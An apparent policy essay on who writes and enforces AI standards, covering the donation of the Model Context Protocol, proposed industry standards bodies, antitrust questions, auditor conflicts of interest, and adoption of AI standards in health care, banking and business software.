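An AI system that books meetings or issues refunds has to connect to other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a shared format for these connections. If ten AI applications each needed a custom connector to each of 50 tools, developers would have to build 500. With a shared protocol they need 60 pieces of software, one for each application and one for each tool. A retailer could connect its order database once and later switch models without rebuilding the connection.

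Cloud providers stand to gain from a shared format because they sell access to many models, as well as databases and other tools. The format makes each of these products useful to more customers. But it also makes it harder for providers to keep customers by offering tools that work only with their own AI. While Anthropic owned the protocol, cloud providers that built products around it also risked a competitor in AI models changing it.

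Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025, according to its announcement, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the fund's aim as a neutral home for open-source technology for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The fund's eight platinum members include Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft (Linux Foundation, 2025).

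The Stack reports that the eight platinum members paid $350,000 each, or $2.8 million in total, for influence over "the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". If each had one equal vote, the three large cloud companies would need two allies for a majority. These powers concern the foundation and do not include the wording of the protocol, so the payments are not evidence that cloud providers now write MCP.

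The transfer changed who controls MCP more than what it contains. The cloud providers gained a formal say in the organisation that looks after it, and Anthropic gave up sole ownership. Smaller companies can join at the gold or silver level. Other parts of the system remain closed. Even if an agent uses MCP for every connection, its permissions, logs and stored data can sit in one provider's platform, and these may be harder to move than the connectors.

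### When openness pays

Cloud providers' preferences on standards seem to depend on their market position, although critics of industry influence sometimes assume that all providers want standards to be weak or closed. Suppose provider A has 600 customers, B has 300 and C has 100. A new switching rule leads 10% of each provider's customers to leave, and they divide equally between the other two. A loses 60 customers and gains 20, B loses 30 and gains 35, and C loses 10 and gains 45. The market leader shrinks by 7% while the smallest provider grows by 35%. If the leavers prefer larger providers, B gains more than C, but A still loses. C therefore has good reason to support strict rules on switching, and the recitals of the Data Act present easier switching as a way to lower entry barriers for new providers.

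Certification can have the opposite effect because of its fixed costs. A strict security audit can suit the market leader and hurt C, which might prefer a cheaper self-assessment. In the draft EUCS, by contrast, the ownership clause was among the strictest requirements, and large American providers had the most to lose from it, while a small European provider might have met it without changing anything. In each case, a provider's interest depends on how much the requirement costs it compared with its rivals.

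MCP fits this explanation only in part. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all compete with Anthropic in AI models, and all three paid to support a protocol that came from it. That makes sense for companies that did not own the format everyone was starting to use. But Amazon, the largest cloud provider, also joined, although it might have preferred a closed format of its own. It probably joined because it sells access to other companies' models and benefits when those models work with as many tools as possible. This motive is inferred, since the membership list shows only that Amazon paid. If the inference is right, a company can lead the market for computing power and still want open standards for AI agents, and a cloud provider's size alone is a poor guide to which wording it will support.

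## Standards bodies and auditors funded by AI companies

AI companies can also found the organisation that writes the standards. Founders decide who may join, who sits on the board and what to work on first, which ordinary members of SC 42 or JTC 21 cannot do. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had these powers when they set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023.

According to *Adults in the Generative AI Rumpus Room*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, the Forum's objectives were to advance safety research, promote best practices, and share knowledge about risks with policymakers and academics. Futurum Group expected the Forum to develop standards for "frontier" models, the most capable ones, in the hope of informing regulation. These objectives did not give the Forum the power to test a member's model or punish a member that ignored its advice.

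### From a forum to an authority

At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives asked governments for a US-led standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* compares the companies' position to that of sovereign powers, but still recommends accepting the offer and adding enforcement.

A month later Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a detailed version. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a federally overseen body much like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of US stockbrokers. The body would choose benchmarks and threshold scores, and any developer whose model reached the thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab". These developers would voluntarily share new models with the body before release. It would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such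 as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt.

In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) describes the review as starting at least 30 days before release, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". A developer could therefore submit its model three days before launch and still follow his wording.

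The idea quickly attracted support. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it, and even David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter approach, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the first day.

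Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the new body running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). But the White House plan stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

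The three companies then went ahead without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing that month (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). On 24 September, The Information reported that the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

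SAFA's launch is still unconfirmed, and the published details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. The fullest account in the open press is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, which relays The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself.

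The people the working group had discussed for its leadership included former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Nobody had yet approached some of the people discussed. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who runs the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christiano's seat on the foundation's board would create a conflict of interest if SAFA had to rule on an OpenAI model.

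One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would help, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating new institutions. SAFA's planned duties go well beyond the Forum's, but if it has no power over its members, it could end up doing much the same work as the Forum.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses people who work in the industry, monitors the market for manipulation and resolves disputes. US securities law gives FINRA these powers and makes the SEC responsible for overseeing it. The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with SAFA as the press described it in September 2026.

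| Question | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC, for most significant changes, after public comment | The body writes the tests, with federal agencies involved on national security | SAFA itself |
| Who may or must join? | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must | Any developer above the thresholds, voluntarily at first | Undecided beyond the three founders |
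| Who can punish? | FINRA can fine, suspend or expel | Nobody at first; later, a model that fails could not be deployed in the US | Not set out |
| Who hears appeals? | An internal appeals council, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not mentioned | Not reported |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The federal government | No government body |
| Who sits on the board? | More public than industry governors | Must include independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |
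| Who pays? | Members | Mostly industry | Not reported |

Suppose FINRA fines a brokerage $2 million for failing to supervise a broker who cheated his clients. The brokerage can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. If it loses and refuses to pay, FINRA can expel it, which generally bars it from doing business with the public. Resigning first would have the same effect on its business.

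If SAFA finds that a member released a model without running a required test, it can only publish the finding or end the company's membership, unless its founders give it more powers by contract. The company can keep selling the model either way. If three founders funded SAFA equally, a founder that objected to a finding could also leave and withdraw a third of the budget. FINRA doesn't have this problem with any single brokerage, because leaving would hurt the brokerage more than it would hurt FINRA.

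A company that resigned from SAFA in protest would suffer some embarrassment, and its customers might ask why it left. That gives SAFA some influence, particularly if large buyers or insurers start to ask for membership. But a broker expelled from FINRA loses its business by law, so I would not call SAFA a FINRA for AI on the evidence so far.

Hassabis's version comes much closer, since he wanted federal oversight and, eventually, compulsory tests. It would probably need legislation. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, and its expertise is in securities, not software.

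Even FINRA, with all of these powers, has a reputation for leniency. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. If compliance costs a firm $10 million a year and it can expect a $6 million fine every third year, ignoring the rule saves it $8 million a year on average. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the brokerages that fund it.

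Kahn also reports an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", which would warn off investors, it labelled none. SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label, using public records of complaints, regulatory actions and ties to previously expelled firms. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has a commercial interest in finding bad brokers, but if its criteria were even roughly right, it is hard to explain why FINRA labelled no firms.

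These criticisms matter for AI because Hassabis proposed copying industry funding, the feature critics blame. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, two of them former government AI advisers, point out that FINRA tries to counter the influence of this funding by having more public governors than industry ones. But critics worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board's priorities shift. Hassabis asked for independent experts on the board but did not say they should be a majority.

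### The companies left outside

Other AI companies mostly object to who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's September proposal the latest attempt by "Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape regulation, as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He argued that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" could not be allowed to write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

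Cohere competes with all three founders for business customers, so it has commercial reasons to object. It does not seem to oppose standards in general. In November 2026 it signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to permit some independent testing. Six governments also signed, but Meta did not, and neither did Google, one of SAFA's founders. BetaKit notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

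李 relays that the White House plan for a new regulator stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. If that is accurate, Meta and Nvidia's opposition helped produce a body that three of their competitors or customers would run alone. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every size, so it could lose sales if rules slowed them down. Meta would have to follow tests that its rivals helped design. Both motives are inferences, and either chief executive may simply think the rules are premature.

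Open-model developers publish their models' internal parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify a copy. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers will probably stay out of SAFA's first round of evaluations, although the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Staying out lets them avoid the tests at first, but they may later have to meet benchmarks and thresholds that others chose.

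As with cloud certification, the fixed cost of an evaluation would burden small developers most. They might argue for cheaper or publicly funded tests if the founders included them in these decisions.

The exclusion also leaves a safety gap. If testers find a dangerous ability after release, the developer of a closed model can change it or cut off access, but the developer of an open model cannot recall downloaded copies, so testing before release matters more for open models. Hassabis wanted the tests to cover both open and closed frontier models, and wanted open-source representatives on the board. SAFA's reported first round therefore departs from his proposal on a point where his reasoning seems sound to me. The founders may just be starting with the models they control, which is easier to organise.

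### Antitrust and the agreed pause

US antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal, almost regardless of the competitors' reasons. It judges most other cooperation, including most standard-setting, by its effect on competition. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank, responded to an inquiry that the US antitrust agencies opened in February 2026 by saying that the relevant question is whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation.

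If three developers agree on a common test of whether a model can write malicious software, each can still release its models whenever it likes. The test saves them work and may help their customers compare products. If they instead agree not to release new models for six months, they are restricting output, even if they have excellent safety reasons, and customers go without better or cheaper products for that time.

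Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that legal risk will deter even clearly beneficial joint tests, while commercial competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers the harder case of a coordinated pause, which Anthropic had raised as a possibility, and warns that antitrust law might prevent it.

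In September, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, responded a few days later without naming Anthropic. He said when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". He argued that the regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the incumbents coordinate. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set federal policy on AI.

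SAFA's founders disagreed about the waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to discuss it. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows cooperation to prevent catastrophes, and pointed to an earlier statement by the authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether competitors who agree to slow the release of new abilities need special protection or whether existing law is enough. The Chamber's members include many large companies, so it is not neutral either.

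Most of this dispute disappears if testing AI is treated separately from slowing its development. Lehane is probably right that SAFA needs no exemption to write tests or certify auditors, so long as outsiders can use the results on fair terms. Ferguson's suspicion applies more strongly to an agreed pause. Hassabis wanted his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if the situation became serious enough, and that power would be the hardest to exercise lawfully without the government.

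US courts have sometimes held that antitrust law gives way where the SEC actively supervises the conduct in question. A body under the SEC could have tried to use that argument to defend a slowdown. SAFA could not, because as reported it would have no supervisor. Its founders would have to either accept the legal risk or ask for an exemption that the FTC chairman already distrusts.

### Who has the staff and the computers

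The best argument for an industry body is that testing the most capable models takes a great deal of computing power and people who understand how the models work, most of whom work for the developers. Hassabis thought the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire them. Nguyen and colleagues, who are much more sceptical of industry control, agree that people who can test frontier models properly are the scarcest resource, and that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies.

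Government testing, the alternative to industry-funded auditing, is difficult to carry out. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already tests some models, but some members of SAFA's working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. According to Kahn, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. Barring people who have worked for AI companies removes one conflict of interest, but doing so consistently would exclude a large share of the people who can do the job.

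A shortage of government testers is a reason to use AI companies' money and staff, but not to let the companies decide what counts as safe. Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work into three parts with separate funding. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, which a body such as MLCommons could maintain. Organisations with a record of serving the public interest would do the testing, for example the research institute RAND on national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology on civil rights.

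Under this arrangement, an Anthropic engineer could help build the software that runs 10,000 attacks on a model but would have no vote on how many are allowed to succeed. I find this division more convincing than a board with balanced membership because it limits what the industry's money can buy. Its weak point is that Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the neutral money, and the White House had just failed to agree on a regulator that would have cost taxpayers very little.

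Outside testers also need access to models. Developers currently decide, for each release, which testers get access and what they can examine, and usually require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Nguyen and colleagues propose a multi-year agreement that covers both funding and access, including access to models the company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either.

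Some developers worry about handing over their models, and testers worry about handing over their questions, because a developer could then train its model to answer them correctly. Software can in principle run the test while hiding the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. In a 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute, the non-profit OpenMined kept the two apart, and the computation took just over a minute. However, MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the demonstration used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, instead of a frontier model, and five rows of a public data set instead of confidential questions about biological weapons.

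A later collaboration involving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite published its method but no score. Google DeepMind staff wrote that under this arrangement "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is useful progress and weakens the claim that only a developer can test its own model, but it still relies on the developer to cooperate and to provide the same model that customers will get.

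### Who pays the auditor

A company that wants an AI audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, as with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. An auditor that finds serious faults may lose the client, and other companies that hear about it may avoid that auditor. A company can also ask several auditors how they would do the audit and hire the one with the most lenient approach.

Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. The conflict of interest may be even worse in AI. A large accounting firm with 1,000 clients paying similar fees loses 0.1% of its income if one leaves, but an auditor that specialises in frontier models might have only four clients and would lose a quarter. It could not easily replace that client, because the United States has only a few frontier model developers.

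There is good evidence from pollution auditing that payment affects audit results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. A model's safety is harder to measure than pollution, so the effect on AI audits could be smaller, or the repeat measurements could be harder to arrange. But the experiment suggests that changing who picks and pays the auditor can matter a great deal even when the standard stays the same.

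Under the White House accord on advanced AI, companies hire their own auditors. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and the Associated Press described it at the time as a voluntary arrangement to "self-police". The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report from December, gives the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and a committee of independent board members was to meet to review compliance.

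The accord requires companies to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, so an auditor could start work without knowing exactly what to check. The standards are also internal to each company, so Google's and OpenAI's auditors may check different things. Independent directors might take the work seriously, since shareholders can sue them if they ignore warnings. But the accord gives no outside body the power to reject a weak auditor, and I see little in the published milestones to stop a company from changing auditors after a bad report.

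SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, after reviewing their plans for reducing risk. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, a form of safe harbour. The attorney general could have withdrawn the designation of an organisation that did its work badly. But developers could have chosen among the designated organisations, which might have competed by being lenient. The attorney general would have needed enough technical staff to detect this.

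AB 1405, from the same year, would have required people who audit AI systems under state law to enrol with a state agency before starting work, and would have given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment makes it harder for a disgraced auditor to set up again under another name, but it does not change who chooses or pays the auditor.

Suppose a developer's auditor finds that the company skipped a test for help with cyberattacks, and the developer objects. Under the White House accord, the dispute stays inside the company, among the auditor, the managers and the board committee. Under SB 813, the certifier could have refused a certificate, and the developer would have lost its protection in court unless it found another certifier. Under AB 1405, anyone who learned that the auditor had dropped the finding under pressure could have reported the auditor to the state. If SAFA had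 certified the auditor, it could threaten to withdraw the certification, but SAFA's founders include three of the companies most likely to hire auditors.

None of these arrangements uses the method from Gujarat. In an AI version, each developer might pay $5 million a year into a common fund, and an independent office would assign an auditor from an approved list, rotate it every few years and pay another team to repeat a sample of the tests. Developers could no longer choose an auditor they trust with their secrets, so they would need strict confidentiality rules and a right to object to an auditor with ties to a competitor. The office would also need a source of authority. SAFA could run such a fund only if its board were independent enough to make decisions the founders opposed.

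Public regulators could assign auditors more easily, provided they had the staff. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation, backed by a new regulator and penalties (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). Responding to Hassabis's proposal, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted independent auditors to check compliance and a clear timetable for making the rules mandatory.

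## How standards are taken up in different sectors

Adopting an AI safety standard can mean very different things. A hospital can join a coalition that publishes guidance on AI, which requires filling in a form and perhaps paying a fee. It can pay an assessor to certify that it has sensible policies. Or it can test its sepsis-warning software on its own patients' records every few months and switch the software off when it starts to miss cases. Patients are safer only if someone does the testing. Published adoption figures mostly count organisations that have signed up, sometimes count certificates, and almost never measure what staff do.

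### Health care

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a non-profit founded by clinicians to agree on good practice for medical AI. Its early members included the Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford, as well as Google and Microsoft, which sell AI to hospitals. It relies on its roughly 3,000 members for money and expertise. Hospitals don't have to follow its documents, so in June 2025 it partnered with the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most US hospitals. Hospitals care about accreditation because it is one of the usual ways to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people.

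The Joint Commission (2025) announced the partnership with a headline about adopting AI guidance in more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes. The partners had not yet published any joint guidance, so the figure can only describe the share they hoped to reach.

The Joint Commission and CHAI released their first guidance in September 2025. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) describes it as non-binding but in line with what the US Food and Drug Administration tells makers of AI medical devices. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), an article in *JAMA*, the guidance recommends that hospitals ask suppliers for data on bias and for model cards, which are short descriptions of how a model works and how well it performs. It also recommends that hospitals test tools on local data, audit them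 regularly for bias, and train staff for their particular roles.

The partners' guidance lets each organisation interpret the policies flexibly and fit them into its existing processes (CHAI, 2025). Two hospitals could therefore both claim to follow it, even if one tested a tool on 5,000 local records and the other on 50.

DHInsights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports that the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on this guidance in June 2026. HIT Consultant (2025) had said that the Joint Commission would offer it to more than 22,000 organisations. However, 24x7 Magazine describes a certificate for hospitals, small rural "critical access" hospitals and health systems, and the United States has only about 6,000 hospitals. The 22,000 figure counts all the Joint Commission's customers, which is more than the number of organisations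 that can apply for the certificate, let alone hold it.

The Joint Commission's certificate, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, covers an organisation's procedures. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) explains that the certificate does not evaluate individual AI products or uses, so a certified hospital may still use a poor sepsis tool.

Some hospitals wanted the certificate. MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* quotes Aaron Miri, a senior executive at the hospital group Baptist Health, as saying that his organisation and many others had long awaited it. Launch announcements usually include praise, but his reason is believable: hospitals now use AI in clinical, administrative and support work and want a recognised framework for managing it. The Joint Commission also has a competitor in URAC, another accreditation organisation, which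 was preparing its own health care AI accreditation for late 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification* (2025). A hospital that finds one programme too demanding may be able to choose the other.

The strongest opposition has come from the US government. In autumn 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy health secretary, said that CHAI did not speak for his department and objected that large companies could use it to set rules for start-ups. In 2024, Republican members of Congress had raised a similar objection to plans for private laboratories that would test medical AI, because some of the organisations involved also develop AI products. These objections concern the coalition's membership and do not show that a technology company shaped any particular recommendation. Asking for model cards probably suits large suppliers, which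 already write them, but hospitals need the information either way.

### Banking

Banks adopt AI frameworks under more pressure than hospitals do, because supervisors already inspect how banks use statistical models. US supervisors have issued guidance on this since 2011.

In February 2026 the US Treasury published an AI risk framework for financial services. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit backed by banks and their trade associations, had developed it with more than 100 financial institutions. The framework turns the four functions of NIST's framework into about 230 control objectives. A bank answers a questionnaire about how much it relies on AI, and its answers determine which objectives apply. A small bank that only uses a chatbot bought from a vendor has fewer objectives to meet than a national bank that uses models to decide who gets a mortgage.

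The framework is voluntary. A bank that ignores it breaks no law but has to explain its own method to its examiners, which may be harder than pointing to a document they know. The figure of more than 100 institutions refers to those that helped write the framework, not to banks that use it, and some of those institutions may use only parts of it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. It then brought banks and technology companies into a consortium called Veritas to turn the principles into methods that a bank could apply, starting with uses such as credit scoring. A later project, MindForge, dealt with generative AI. In November 2025 the regulator proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions generally. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but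 it considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

In both countries the industry supplied much of the detail, and the supervisor gave firms the reason to use it. Inspections are better evidence of a firm's practice than consortium membership, since a bank could sign up to every available framework and still have many known software flaws waiting for repair. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how firms were preparing for AI models with hacking abilities. According to Mondaq, it found that these models discover software flaws faster than many firms can fix them, and that firms' controls and human oversight mattered more than which model they used.

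### Business software

Companies that sell software to other businesses have mostly turned to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that Microsoft staff helped to write. CEPA, a think tank, reported in August 2026 that Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all held certificates. The firms pay for certification themselves, mainly for their customers' sake. Snowflake, a data company with a certified platform, says large buyers have begun to add questions about AI governance to tenders and supplier checks (*ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained*). Quadrasystems.net, a small Indian supplier, reports the same of purchasing teams in banking, pharmaceuticals and health care (press release, *Quadrasystems.net Among the First in India to Achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, 2026). Both companies want buyers to value the certificate, but they also answer tenders, so they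 should know what buyers ask.

Few organisations are certified to ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 worldwide by mid-2026 and adds that ISO keeps no official consolidated count. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the total below 500 early in the year. EVS, the Estonian standards body, notes in *ISO/IEC 42001* that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025. That statistic covers the roughly 1.5 million firms with at least ten employees, so about 300,000 used AI. Even if there were 500 certificates and all belonged to these firms, only about one in 600 would have one.

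A count of certificates also doesn't show how much each one covers. CEPA notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft certified only parts of their AI operations, and Quadrasystems.net's certificate covers its AI practice. By contrast, WAM's *DIFC becomes first financial centre to achieve ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for AI governance* describes one certificate for Dubai's financial centre as covering an "ecosystem" of more than 10,000 registered companies. Adding those companies to the total would make worldwide adoption look more than 20 times as large, but it seems unlikely that an auditor examined how each of them manages AI.

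*The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (Tesseract Academy, 2026) shows that buyers have difficulty checking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard's annex lists 38 controls, and each firm declares which of them apply to it in a "Statement of Applicability". The certificate doesn't show which ones the firm left out. NIST publishes a table linking its own framework to the standard, but none of the table's 281 references is to one of the 38 controls, so firms moving between the two documents have to match the controls themselves.

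Certifiers also started work before they had specific rules. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, but ISO (2025) did not publish its requirements for the bodies that audit against it until July 2025. For about 19 months, national accreditation bodies had to judge certifiers by more general criteria. BSI (2026), a large certifier, now has accreditation for this standard from American, British and Dutch bodies. Yet when Tesseract Academy searched the public register of UKAS, the British accreditation body, nine months after BSI had announced its approval, it found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001. (The date itself is in dispute: CEPA gives January 2026, while Tesseract Academy traced BSI's announcement to 17 November 2025.)

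Tesseract Academy sells checks of this kind, so it benefits if buyers worry, but its advice is easy to follow. It advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the Statement of Applicability, and the date the certifier was accredited for this particular standard.

Some firms may also be buying ISO/IEC 42001 certification for a legal benefit it does not provide. ISMS.online told potential customers that the standard was "the leading candidate" for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, although JTC 21 had already drafted a different standard, EN 18286, for the Act's quality-management requirement. CEPA expects companies to end up using both standards. It thinks large companies can manage the duplication, but small ones may struggle to pay the consultants and auditors.

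### What adoption costs a small firm

The best evidence on these costs comes from *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which is based on interviews with 23 European organisations that build or use AI. The organisations had between five and about 4,000 employees, and included the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The interviewees worked in health care, finance, manufacturing, transport, law and other sectors.

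Providers of high-risk systems expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. One medical technology company estimated that certification would cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies estimated costs of €200,000–300,000 a year. Such costs are proportionally much larger for small firms. At an average salary cost of €70,000, a 15-person start-up has a payroll of about €1 million, so €100,000 would add nearly 10%, while €300,000 would add only about 0.1% to the payroll of a 4,000-person company.

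The companies interviewed also complained that they had too little time to comply. They expected only six to eight months between the publication of the standards and the original deadline of August 2026. Most said it typically takes 12 months to comply with a single standard such as ISO 27001, even with outside help, though a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, *Making digital regulation work*, gives a range of 6–12 months. JTC 21 was planning about 35 standards and related documents, although the work of complying with them would overlap.

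Kilian and colleagues recommended a postponement, and legislators later granted one. A firm that started on EN 18286 when the Official Journal cited it in October 2026 has nearly 14 months before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027. By the interviewees' estimate, that is enough time for one standard, but it does not help with the standards that are still unfinished.

Experience with regulation mattered almost as much as size. Medical companies that already complied with EU medical device rules could reuse their procedures, and one health care provider thought the change would be easier for it than for firms in previously unregulated fields. Education companies had no such experience. Financial start-ups feared that very detailed requirements would favour established institutions, as they believed earlier EU payment rules had done. Some health and legal technology companies thought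 regulation might increase trust in their products, which gives them a reason to adopt standards even when doing so is expensive.

Only a small fraction of the interviewees were active in standardisation, most of the smaller firms took part rarely or irregularly, and several thought the process favoured large corporations. These accounts are consistent with the shortage of small firms on the committees, though they reflect only the firms' own views. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the same concern about small firms and citizens.

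The same paper notes that the European Commission has asked JTC 21 only for standards that apply across all sectors. This can cause problems. For example, one legal software company struggled to reconcile the AI Act's logging requirements with lawyers' duty of secrecy, which differs between EU countries. Some industries have their own documents, including a British standard for validating health care AI and an international one for AI in road vehicles, but neither gives a firm a presumption of conformity with the Act.

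Other firms expect to follow the high-risk standards even though the law does not require it, because some of their customers will be subject to the Act and others want reassurance. Defence companies fall outside the Act but still see advantages in following its standards when they work with civilian partners. A future count of firms using the standards could therefore include many that have no legal duty to do so.

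The study's 23 organisations are too few to represent European industry, and its figures are forecasts that firms made before the standards were final. The three researchers also have a stake in the subject. Kilian runs CertifAI, which sells AI testing, and sits on the board of the German AI Association, which represents AI companies. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. Companies that want a later deadline have reason to give high estimates. The difference between large and small firms is more reliable than the exact figures, because it follows from fixed costs and would remain even if every estimate were too high by half.

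### Images and video

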